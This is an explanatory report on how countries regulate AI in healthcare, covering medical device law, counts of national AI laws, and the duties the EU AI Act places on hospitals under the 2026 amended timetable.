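# Rules for AI in healthcare across countries, and whether voluntary frameworks can fill the gaps

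## What counts as a rule for AI in a hospital, and what counts as a gap?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, predict which patients are about to deteriorate, and write clinical notes. Few countries have passed laws specifically for these tools. In most places, they fall under older, more general laws on medical devices, patient data, the licensing of doctors and hospitals, and negligence. Governments, professional bodies and standards organisations have also issued a large body of voluntary guidance.

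A country without AI-specific law (binding law written for AI) still has older laws that can cover AI. *One tool, many rulebooks* (2026), an article in the radiology news outlet AuntMinnieEurope, describes a radiologist in Vienna and another in Dubai who open the same worklist, on which the same AI tool has flagged the same three chest scans. Austria has the EU AI Act, the bloc's 2024 statute on AI, and Dubai has no equivalent. Dubai does have health-data rules and policy requirements from its health authority, and patients there have rights to confidentiality and to an understandable account of their diagnosis and treatment. The gap in Dubai is the lack of a legal category of high-risk AI, an AI-specific check before sale, compulsory retention of system logs, and fines scaled to turnover.

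### Five layers of rules

Product approval comes first, under medical device law, which covers how products with a medical purpose, including software, are assessed before sale and monitored afterwards. Its duties fall mainly on the developer, meaning whoever builds a system and puts it on the market (the EU AI Act uses the word "provider"). In the EU, a product generally needs a conformity assessment before it can carry the CE mark. This is a check, often by an outside body, that the product meets legal requirements. According to ICT&health's *How the world regulates AI in health* (2026), Europe, the United States, Australia and China all govern medical AI mainly through device law and require more evidence for riskier products. But China puts most AI devices in its highest risk class, while the United States puts most in its middle one.

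The next layer is the duties of the deployer, meaning whoever uses an AI system in its own work, here usually the hospital. Most of these duties are not specific to AI. A hospital must hold a licence, employ competent staff, maintain its equipment and allow inspections. Far fewer places impose duties specific to AI, such as assigning a trained person to oversee a tool.

Professional licensing rules apply to individual clinicians. A doctor who acts on bad advice from software has still made a clinical decision, which a licensing board can review like any other. Data protection laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the US health privacy statute HIPAA, govern who may see patient data, for what purpose, and where the data may go. A tool can comply with these laws without being clinically useful.

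Liability comes last because it generally matters once a patient has been harmed. This law, too, is mostly old. Product liability applies to manufacturers of defective products, and negligence applies to hospitals and clinicians who fail to take reasonable care.

In England, a different institution oversees each layer. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates devices, the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals, the General Medical Council registers doctors, a separate regulator handles data protection, and the courts decide negligence claims. None of them is responsible for a hospital's AI tool from purchase to retirement.

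### Binding rules and voluntary frameworks

A binding rule, or hard law, is a statute, regulation or licence condition that a public body can enforce. A voluntary framework, or soft law, is guidance, a set of principles, a standard or a certification scheme that sets expectations but carries no direct legal penalty. The distinction between the two is not always sharp.

In *The Concept of Legalization*, an article about international agreements, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) divide a rule's legal character into three properties. Obligation is how far the rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each property is a matter of degree and can vary independently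 of the others. A national statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three, while technical standards score high on precision but low on obligation and delegation.

The scheme applies well to hospitals. Negligence law imposes a strong obligation and gives courts full authority, but "take reasonable care" is a very imprecise rule. The Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute, has the same profile, and Abbott and colleagues rank it as virtually equal to fully hard law because courts supply the missing detail over time. A charter of AI principles usually scores low on obligation, authority and precision.

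Some of the most important documents in the field fall between binding law and voluntary guidance. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains which programs it regards as devices. The document is guidance and binds neither the agency nor the public, but it is very precise, with 32 numbered examples of software that counts as a device, and the FDA enforces the underlying statute. A developer who ignores the guidance has broken no rule by doing so, but may well have broken the statute as the FDA reads it. The EU has a close parallel in *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), written by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member-state representatives. It too has no legal force, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a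 binding interpretation. In both places, anyone who wants to know what the law means for a given product starts with guidance that is not binding.

Abbott and colleagues also separate a rule's legal form from its content and its effect. An explicitly non-binding text can contain the same demands as a statute, and how hard a rule is doesn't determine whether people follow it, so compliance has to be checked separately. Their definition does not require a sovereign with the power to coerce, because international law mostly has none. Hospitals are subject to inspectors and courts, so for them it is more useful to draw the line at whether a public body can enforce the rule.

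The usual argument for combining statutes with voluntary rules is speed. *Why Is It Important to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in the Healthcare Sector?* (2024), by CLIAS, a Latin American research centre on AI in health, warns that parliaments move so slowly that a statute can be out of date by the time it passes, while voluntary rules adapt quickly but lead to uneven compliance and may put patients at risk. CLIAS favours setting the principles in statute and leaving technical detail to agencies.

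### When software is a medical device

Whether the product layer applies depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, published a common definition in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013). Software as a medical device is software that its maker intends for one or more medical purposes, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, and that achieves them without being part of a physical device. It can run on an ordinary computer or phone. UK government guidance, *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software*, repeats the definition word for word.

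Whether software qualifies as a medical device depends on the use its manufacturer intends, as shown in its specifications, instructions and other published information. IMDRF adds that sales and marketing material can count as evidence, so if a company advertises its software as a diagnostic tool, disclaiming diagnosis in the manual may not keep it from qualifying. How a doctor actually uses the software does not affect whether it qualifies. Under the EU guidance, the risk of harm to patients does not affect this either, although it does affect how strictly the law treats software that qualifies.

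The manufacturer is then legally responsible for the device, and a hospital that only installs it takes on none of that responsibility. But if a hospital modifies a device and makes it available under its own name, it becomes the manufacturer of the modified version under the IMDRF definition.

### Three tools

Rules apply unevenly to hospital AI, such as a chest-CT triage tool bought from a vendor, a sepsis alert in the hospital's electronic record system, and a general chatbot that a doctor uses to draft a diagnosis.

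The CT triage tool, which analyses scans and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's list, is easy to classify. Under the US statute, software for clinicians is excluded from the definition of a device only if it meets four conditions: it does not analyse medical images or signals, it works on ordinary medical information, it supports a professional's decision with recommendations, and it lets the professional independently review the basis for them. The triage tool fails the first condition because it analyses images. In the EU, MDCG treats computer-aided detection as a device, and software that informs diagnosis belongs at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong output could plausibly cause serious deterioration or surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible decline.

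A sepsis alert is harder to classify. Sepsis is a severe, often fatal response to infection, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* gives a 4% rise in mortality for each hour's delay in treatment. The model in that study comes from Epic, a large US vendor of record systems. It uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication, and it learns from local data. In the EU, a record system that only stores and transfers files is not a device, but a module inside it that serves a medical purpose is, so only part of a product may count as a device.

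The FDA reaches a similar result in a different way. It counts software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and sounds an alert as a device, because the software gives a specific diagnostic output and the clinician has too little time to check the reasoning. Urgency also makes people more likely to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The agency is willing to forgo oversight of some software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk, but not if the software predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

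US practice has not matched that position. MedCity News (2026) reported that many sepsis tools have run without FDA review as general clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations). Some developers did go through FDA review. Prenosis obtained authorisation in April 2024, and its chief executive told MedTech Dive that it had sought clearance before the agency set out the requirement. Bayesian Health applied in March 2025 and waited until 30 April 2026 for clearance, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Two hospitals can therefore run sepsis alerts that do much the same job, even though FDA has reviewed only one of them.

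Device law mostly doesn't cover a general chatbot, because its maker offers it for writing, coding and questions of every kind and claims no medical purpose. This holds even when a doctor types in a patient's symptoms and asks for a list of possible diagnoses. Similar technology can be cleared as a device when its maker seeks clearance for a medical product, as the company UpDoc did. The law firm McGuireWoods describes UpDoc's product, which is built on language models that talk to patients and which FDA cleared in December 2025.

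The EU and the US would treat a chatbot sold specifically to doctors for diagnosis differently. EU guidance classes software as a medical device if it combines patient data with algorithms to recommend a diagnosis. The US FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, as long as a clinician reviews and finalises the result. The software must also meet the FDA's remaining criteria, including that the clinician can review the basis for its suggestions.

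The product layer is only one of five, and the others thin out much less.

| Layer | Chest-CT triage tool | Sepsis alert in the record system | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product approval | Covered by device law in the EU and US | A device in principle; many US tools have run without review | Usually none, as the maker claims no medical purpose |
| Duties on the hospital | General duties of safe care; AI-specific duties in few countries | The same, though the hospital may also choose alert settings | The same, though managers may not know of the use |
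| Professional licensing | Radiologist answers for the reading | Clinician answers for the response to the alert | Doctor answers for the diagnosis |
| Data protection | Applies to the scans | Applies to the records | Applies if the doctor enters identifiable details |
| Liability | Product liability and negligence | Product liability and negligence | Negligence of doctor or hospital; the maker's position is less clear |

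Unlike the CT tool, the chatbot is not checked before anyone uses it. The rules that still apply to it depend heavily on the individual doctor's judgement, or on someone bringing a claim after something has gone wrong.

### Four kinds of gap

A regulatory gap is a use of AI in healthcare for which no binding rule establishes who must check it, how they must check it, or who is responsible if it causes harm. These gaps have different causes, and a new statute would close only some of them.

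Chatbots are the clearest case of a gap where no rule exists, at least for checking the product. AuntMinnieEurope reports that language models already draft radiology reports and support diagnosis without CE marking or formal clinical validation, and that no national authority has directly addressed the practice. The EU AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, but those duties do not determine whether a given model is fit for use on a ward.

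More often a rule covers the product but not its use. Approval shows that a tool met the legal standard on the evidence its maker submitted, but a hospital's own patients may differ from those in that evidence. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2026 study, followed version 2 of Epic's sepsis model through 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. It measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results ran from 0.82 to 0.92, with marked differences between institutions and many false alarms. The study recommends local validation, a hospital's own test of a tool on its own patients, and notes that health systems commonly install such tools without it. A check before sale also cannot catch a later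 decline in performance. CLIAS cites work by the news outlet STAT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a sepsis algorithm's area under the curve fell from 0.73 to 0.53 over ten years as coding practices, patients and treatment changed.

A rule may exist on paper without yet applying, or without anyone to enforce it. AuntMinnieEurope credits European law with giving the Vienna radiologist's tool a conformity assessment, assigned human oversight and retained logs. Device law already requires the assessment, but the AI Act's high-risk duties, including oversight and logging, would not apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028 under a deal that the same article says was provisionally agreed in May 2026. Many member states had also not publicly finished naming the authorities that are to enforce the Act by the August 2025 deadline. On those points, Vienna and Dubai differ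 less for now than a comparison of statutes would suggest. US sepsis alerts are another example, because FDA reads the statute as covering them, yet many have run without review.

Finally, rules can conflict. CLIAS raises this problem for federal countries such as Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, where national and provincial governments may each regulate health AI. It expects higher compliance costs and slower adoption if they fail to coordinate, though this is more a forecast than a record of cases. Overlapping rules are easier to find than contradictory ones. For example, an AI module in a European record system may have to satisfy device law, the AI Act and, if its maker claims that it exchanges data with the record system, the rules of the European Health Data Space. A developer can comply with all three, at extra cost. If obeying one rule means breaking another, however, a hospital has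 no lawful way to use the tool until a legislature or a court resolves the conflict.

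## How many countries have rules written for AI?

At the end of 2024, about 15% of the world's countries had binding laws written for AI, according to *AI regulation in healthcare around the world* (Busch, Geis and colleagues, 2025), which covered 197 countries and territories. Earlier comparisons were much narrower. *Global AI Governance in Healthcare* (2024), for example, covers 14 jurisdictions.

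Felix Busch, of the Technical University of Munich's hospital, and twelve co-authors searched PubMed and Google Scholar for each country's name together with "artificial intelligence" and words such as "law", "strategy" and "framework". They also used government documents and media reports, and sorted the countries into four groups.

| Status in December 2024 | All countries | Global South | Global North |
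|---|---|---|---|
| Binding AI-specific law | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Draft law | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Non-binding guidance or strategy | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| Nothing found | 93 | 82 | 11 |
| Total | 197 | 136 | 61 |

The team found nothing for the countries in the bottom group, but rules may still exist there. The team mostly cited English versions of documents, so it could easily have missed an untranslated circular from a health ministry.

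The EU accounts for much of the large contrast between North and South. Without the EU's 27 members, one of the North's 34 countries had a binding law, compared with two of the South's 136, so the two groups hardly differ on that measure. The gap in the bottom row also narrows but remains, with 32% of the non-EU North having nothing, compared with 60% of the South. With the EU included, Southern governments were somewhat more likely than Northern ones to have stopped at a strategy or guidance.

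Busch and colleagues posted the review as a preprint in January 2025. It was still a preprint in November 2025, and they had promised to release the full dataset once a journal accepted the review.

Other researchers have cited these numbers, sometimes incorrectly. Shahid, Nisha and colleagues (2026) write in *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* that around 60.3% of the world's nations lack "an infrastructure of AI in healthcare". In the original Busch data, 60.3% is the share of Global South countries without an AI framework or AI law, and the share for all countries is 47.2%. Neither figure measures infrastructure. Shahid and colleagues also report, citing other sources, that only 7.4% of low- and middle-income countries have a national AI strategy. In the Busch data, 7.4% is the share of Global South countries with a draft law, while 30.9% had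 a strategy. The match may be a coincidence, but the 7.4% figure for strategies needs checking before anyone repeats it.

### What stands behind the figure of 30

Of the 30 countries on the list, 27 are EU states that share a single statute, the AI Act. The other three are China, Russia and Bahrain, so the list covered only four bodies of law.

Bahrain should not be counted among the countries with an AI law. The upper house of its parliament, the Shura Council, unanimously approved a 38-article AI bill in April 2024, and several observers mistook this for enactment. Al-Khalifa (2024), in *FALQs*, a guest post for the Law Library of Congress, credits Bahrain with "enacting the region's first comprehensive AI law", but then explains that the bill went to the government for formal drafting and would afterwards return to parliament. According to Darwish, in *AI Regulation Bill Faces Pushback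 as Bahrain Eyes Practical Alternatives*, the government told parliament in a letter that existing laws on data protection, cybercrime and civil liability already covered much of what the bill addressed. It suggested a regulatory sandbox instead, which is a supervised trial where a product is tested while the regulator learns what rules it needs. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain launches national AI policy* describes the bill as still under review in the lower house. In July 2026, a member of the Shura Council was still calling it a draft law in the newspaper Al Bilad (2026).

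Russia has an unusual kind of AI legislation, which sets up sandboxes for testing new products. A 2020 federal law created them in Moscow, and another law extended the approach nationwide, including to medicine. These laws give little guidance to a hospital that has bought a finished product. Russia's health ministry separately set certification standards for medical software in 2021.

China had no general AI statute either. Busch and colleagues describe interim measures on generative AI from 2023 and guidelines on how China's device regulator classifies and reviews medical AI. A proposed AI law existed only as a draft by legal scholars.

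The review also seems to have misclassified Peru. It lists Peru among the countries with drafts and treats Law No. 31814 as a proposal. *Emerging Trends in National Artificial Intelligence Governance for Health* (Leal, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a law, to which a 2025 decree added risk assessments and transparency duties for high-risk systems in health. If that is right, the review's total of 30 is correct only because leaving out Peru cancelled the error of including Bahrain.

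### What a count of AI laws leaves out

Busch and colleagues deliberately excluded medical device law, so they don't count a country as having a binding rule if it regulates medical AI only through device law. They write that no evidence yet shows that updated device guidance is less effective than new AI legislation. That is true, but it's weak support for either approach, because the AI Act's main duties for medical devices do not yet apply and nobody could have compared the results.

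The count also excludes other older laws that apply to AI. *Mapping the regulatory landscape for artificial intelligence*, a study of the EU and ten European countries, identifies 141 binding policies that apply to AI in healthcare and population health, one of which is the AI Act. *Mapping the regulatory landscape of AI in healthcare in Africa* finds no AI-specific regulation in any of 12 African countries, but laws on digital health, data protection, consumer protection and intellectual property affect how hospitals there use AI.

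AI law is also hard to separate consistently from other law. Busch and colleagues report that a US federal certification rule sets binding requirements for AI-based decision support in electronic health records, and that South Korea amended its privacy statute in 2023 to let people refuse some AI-driven decisions or demand an explanation of them. Neither country is on the list of 30, but China is, largely because of its administrative measures and guidelines. The list would be longer if it included every enforceable rule that mentions AI, and shorter if it included only comprehensive statutes.

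Most of the laws on the list are general AI laws that apply to banks and employers as much as to hospitals. AI laws specific to health are much rarer, and *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* found them in only 4 of the 50 countries surveyed. Governments therefore have to decide how a general AI law fits with their medical device rules. In the EU, a medical AI product must satisfy both. In South Korea, the digital medical products law takes precedence where both laws cover the same requirement, according to Leal and colleagues.

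### The count since 2024

Asia's rules have changed most. South Korea's bill had only cleared a subcommittee when Busch and colleagues described it. It was enacted on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Asia's AI laws are finally here and they couldn't be more different*. Vietnam's parliament passed a digital technology law with AI provisions in June 2025, and then a dedicated AI law in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026 and replaced those provisions. Reviews lag behind these changes. Leal and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still present Vietnam's position through the earlier law.

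Kazakhstan, which had not finalised even a draft in December 2024, has had an AI law in force since January 2026, according to *AI legislation* by Comparitech, a consumer technology site. The site also lists El Salvador, though Claudia Ortiz, an opposing voice in the country's assembly, has pointed out that only one provision of its law deals with ethical use. In late 2025, Italy became the first EU member to pass its own AI law, but this does not increase the number of countries with AI rules because the EU's AI Act already applied to Italy.

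Japan and Taiwan have both passed AI laws, but these don't belong with South Korea's and Vietnam's, which a public body can enforce. Japan's AI Promotion Act came into force in June 2025. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker highlights and takeaways* describes it as a light-touch law that encourages companies to cooperate with the government, and AuntMinnieEurope finds no binding obligations in it. Taiwan has passed a basic act on AI, and the newspaper Dawn groups it with Japan as a place that prefers voluntary guidelines to penalties.

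In Latin America, bills have moved slowly. Brazil's Senate approved a comprehensive AI bill in December 2024, but Leal and colleagues report that it has not become law. In Argentina, one bill expired in 2025 and another stalled, according to Comparitech. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* lists two other Argentine proposals, one that Congress began debating in August 2024 and one on personal data from August 2025. Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Mexico all had bills pending at the end of 2024. In Canada, the proposed AI and Data Act died in 2025.

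In early 2026, Comparitech counted 33 of 178 countries with rules written for AI and another 47 working on legislation. Outside the EU, it counted China, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Vietnam and, apparently, Bahrain. Removing Bahrain and adding Peru and Russia gives 34. Including Japan and Taiwan as well would make it 36. A stricter count, limited to laws that impose duties rather than set up sandboxes or promote AI, would drop Russia and El Salvador from the 34, leaving 32. Any of these totals could be slightly low, since a small country can pass a law without much notice abroad.

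In 28 of the 34 countries, some of the law's duties or penalties do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the amended Act takes full effect. The software industry group BSA (2026) reports a grace period in South Korea that suspends penalties for breaching many provisions, while work to adjust the law's definitions and obligations is already under way.

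The table below sorts countries by the strongest kind of rule that the reviews and trackers describe for each. The second column lists countries where device law covers medical AI and the government has added AI guidance or a strategy. Some countries in the third column also regulate devices, but the reviews describe only their AI principles, guidelines or strategies. The last column dates from December 2024, so some entries may have changed.

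| Binding AI law | Device law with AI guidance | Guidance only (examples) | Nothing found (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 EU states, China, Kazakhstan, Peru, South Korea, Vietnam; more limited laws in El Salvador and Russia | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Japan\*, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Taiwan\*, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States | Bahrain, Costa Rica, Egypt, Ghana, Indonesia, Malaysia, Nigeria, Qatar, Rwanda, South Africa, Thailand, United Arab Emirates, Zambia | Afghanistan, Bhutan, Bolivia, Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Paraguay, Syria, Turkmenistan, Venezuela, Yemen |

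\* Has an AI statute without penalties.

A government further to the right hasn't necessarily neglected the subject. Leal and colleagues note that Zambia's digital plans put electricity, broadband and mobile coverage first. A law on AI oversight would have little to regulate in hospitals without reliable power or network connections.

### Demanding bills, few binding duties

Counting countries also hides how much each law requires. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classifies individual provisions instead. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that has influence over how AI is used but is home to no developer of the most advanced models. The twenty jurisdictions include the EU, and the data run to 30 July 2026.

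The mapping covers general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, rather than health. It still matters for hospitals because medical device law applies least to doctors' use of general chatbots. Schwab and colleagues looked for four kinds of provision: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions with ways to detect breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. Where they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no such provision, they recorded the absence as a finding.

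Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The duties that did exist fell mostly on those who deploy, buy or distribute AI, under regimes that regulators already ran for other purposes. In these countries, a hospital that uses a chatbot is therefore more likely to have a legal duty over it than the company that built it.

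Some of the toughest proposals come from countries with small AI industries. Schwab and colleagues single out Kenya and Nigeria for drafting some of the most demanding obligations on developers in the sample, and they judge Brazil and Chile to be legislating ahead of several G7 members. One possible reason is that a government with no leading developer at home has less to lose from strict rules on developers, though the mapping cannot test this because it leaves out the United States and China by design. A strict draft also has few consequences until a parliament votes on it. Kenya and Nigeria would have to regulate companies based abroad, and Schwab and colleagues point out that they can neither license nor tax these companies.

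## What do the binding AI rules of the EU, South Korea and China require of hospitals?

Of the three, only the EU gives hospitals many AI duties of their own, and most of them do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. South Korea places its duties mainly on the companies that build or sell AI. In China, the AI rules that affect hospitals are mostly device registration requirements and limits on what software may do in online care.

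### How a medical tool becomes high-risk in the EU

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A medical tool can be high-risk through device law or because the Act lists its use.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions for the device route. The AI must be a regulated product in its own right, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The law on that product must also require an outside body to assess it before sale. For medical devices, these are called notified bodies.

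The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of answers on how the AI Act fits with device law, treats software in device classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk, but not most class I software. Software that informs a diagnosis is in class IIa or higher, so almost all AI that reads scans or predicts illness is high-risk. High-risk status under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher device class.

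AI inside a larger machine counts as a "safety component" if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger someone. The Commission's example is AI that tunes a household gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, AI that adjusts the flow of an infusion pump would count even if its maker sold it as a convenience.

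Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The entry that matters most to hospitals covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches ambulances or triages emergency patients. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat software that ranks patients in an emergency department as high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. The draft excludes appointment systems, patient identification and the transcription of emergency calls. A listed system remains high-risk even if a clinician reviews its output. If one module of a larger system, such as a hospital's record system, has a listed use, the whole system may become high-risk.

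Another entry covers AI that sorts people by sensitive traits inferred from biometric data. The draft's example is software that films how patients walk and assigns them to early or advanced stages of a disease. Osborne Clarke notes that heart and brain recordings can count as biometric data too, so the list may include some tools for tracking Parkinson's disease or dementia whose makers don't expect it.

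Software that ranks emergency patients and also gives clinical advice about each one is probably both a medical device and a listed use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, requires the developer of such a tool to follow the assessment procedure in device law. But it sets different start dates for listed uses and devices, so the earlier date could apply to a tool that is both.

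### What the developer must do

The developer of a high-risk tool must manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The instructions must explain what the tool can and cannot do. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the intended patients and as free of errors as possible. The developer must check for biases that could harm patients or lead to discrimination, and test the tool against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

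Much of this overlaps with device law, which already demands risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. The Medical Device Coordination Group encourages developers to keep one set of documents and one quality system for both laws. It also says the AI Act covers risks specific to AI, which device law does not explicitly address. The main new task after sale is to monitor, where relevant, how a tool interacts with other AI systems. This matters to a hospital that runs a triage tool, a sepsis alert and a note-writing program side by side.

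A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the developer planned the change in advance and the notified body examined it in the first assessment. This exception lets developers sell tools that keep learning after installation.

### What the hospital must do

The hospital's duties as deployer are in Article 26 of the Act, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a page on the Commission's help site, reproduces in full. A hospital that uses a high-risk tool must:

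- follow the developer's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- ensure that the data it feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the tool and, if using it as instructed may create a risk, suspend it and tell the developer or distributor and the authority without undue delay;
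- report a serious incident immediately, first to the developer, then to the importer or distributor and the authority;
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
- tell affected staff and their representatives before using the tool at work.

Under Article 99, a hospital that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, though each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

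Some duties in the EU AI Act apply only to the uses it lists as high-risk. For example, a hospital must tell patients when AI helps decide their place in the emergency queue. Article 26 doesn't require it to tell patients that AI moved their chest scan up the radiologist's worklist if the tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Hospitals that are public bodies or provide public services must also assess how a listed system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. Under the 2026 amendment, they can reuse parts of their data protection assessment for this.

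Article 26 does not require a hospital to validate an AI tool on its own patients. The hospital must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the developer largely decides what monitoring involves. Epic's sepsis model performed markedly better at some US health systems than at others. A European hospital could install a similar model, follow the instructions and comply with the Act without first finding out how well the model works there. The closest requirement is the duty to check input data, which does not cover how often the tool is right.

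One EU duty already applies to every AI tool, including general chatbots. Since February 2025, hospitals have had to address their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. The law originally required hospitals to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The EU has since softened this, so hospitals must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

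### Tools a hospital builds itself

A hospital can make a medical device for its own patients without a CE mark or a notified body. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) explains the conditions. The hospital must show that no equivalent CE-marked product meets the needs of the patients concerned at the right level of performance. Saving money is not a sufficient reason. The hospital must also have a quality management system, meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, and publish a declaration that it meets them. Once the device is in use, the hospital must review how it performs and correct faults.

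The device must stay within one legal entity and cannot be produced on an industrial scale. Hospitals run by one organisation may share a tool with each other, but not with an independent hospital. The exemption covers software that staff use on site but not apps that patients use at home. Member states can restrict it further.

The same conditions apply when a hospital changes the intended purpose of a device it has bought. If a manufacturer sells a sepsis alert for adults and the hospital uses it on children's wards, the hospital takes on the obligations of an in-house maker. An individual doctor who uses a device outside its stated purpose does not trigger the rule, though national law may regulate such use.

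Because the exemption means that no notified body checks an in-house device, the device cannot become high-risk under the AI Act through device law. A hospital that writes its own sepsis alert therefore avoids the oversight, logging and incident duties it would have for a purchased one. The Medical Device Coordination Group acknowledges that in-house AI carries risks and has promised further guidance. The exemption probably doesn't help with uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, because that listing applies whether or not a notified body checks the tool. An in-house tool for ranking emergency patients would then be high-risk, and the hospital would have the developer's duties as well as its own.

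The Commission has proposed making the exemption easier to use. For in-house laboratory tests, health institutions would no longer have to show that no equivalent product exists, and they could pass a test to another health institution when public health or patient safety justifies it.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses were due to apply. The law firm Cooley lists the old and new dates.

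| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with a weaker duty |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many tools will stay outside the high-risk duties for longer. The Act exempts systems that were on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. In 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group applied "on the market" to each individual product, which would have required every unit sold after the deadline to comply. The European Union chose a more lenient reading, under which one lawful sale before the deadline exempts all later units of the same type and model. A hospital could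 buy a CT triage tool in 2029 and have no Article 26 duties for it if the model went on sale before August 2028 and its design has not changed significantly since.

Developers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. Private hospitals have no such deadline, so in 2031 a public and a private hospital could have different duties for the same older system.

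### Switching off duplicate duties

Developers have complained for years about having to prove similar things under two laws. The amendment lets the Commission limit an AI Act duty for products where device law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. The Commission must do so by 2 August 2027 through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a statute. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three.

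The Commission has the power to lift the requirements for risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy, along with most of the developer's other obligations. That power does not extend to Article 26, so hospitals will keep their duties under it.

In December 2025 the Commission made a separate proposal that would go much further. It would revise device law and move the device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* calls the revision a "disruptive shift". Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements do not apply to products in Section B unless the Commission adopts a further act that applies specific ones. The Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device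 Network. The Council wanted to keep both laws applying to devices and prevailed in the May negotiations, so the July amendment left devices in Section A, though it moved machinery to Section B. MedTech Europe, the device industry's lobby group, responded that the revision of device law was the critical means of addressing its remaining concerns.

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues for moving medical devices so that one law covers both the device and its AI. Device law already requires a company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples to prove that the software works and to monitor it after sale. The group says a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat that work without adding any meaningful safety check for patients. It also argues that the risk from the AI cannot be separated from the risk from the device.

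The TÜV association, which represents German testing bodies, objects to the move. Its members earn money from assessments and MedTech Europe's members pay for them, so both groups have a financial interest. But the amendment itself supports the objection, since it describes the AI Act as complementing product law by dealing with bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. Supporters of the move reply that device law would absorb these requirements. A specialist at the testing company TÜV SÜD, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, expects them in effect to move into an annex of the device regulations.

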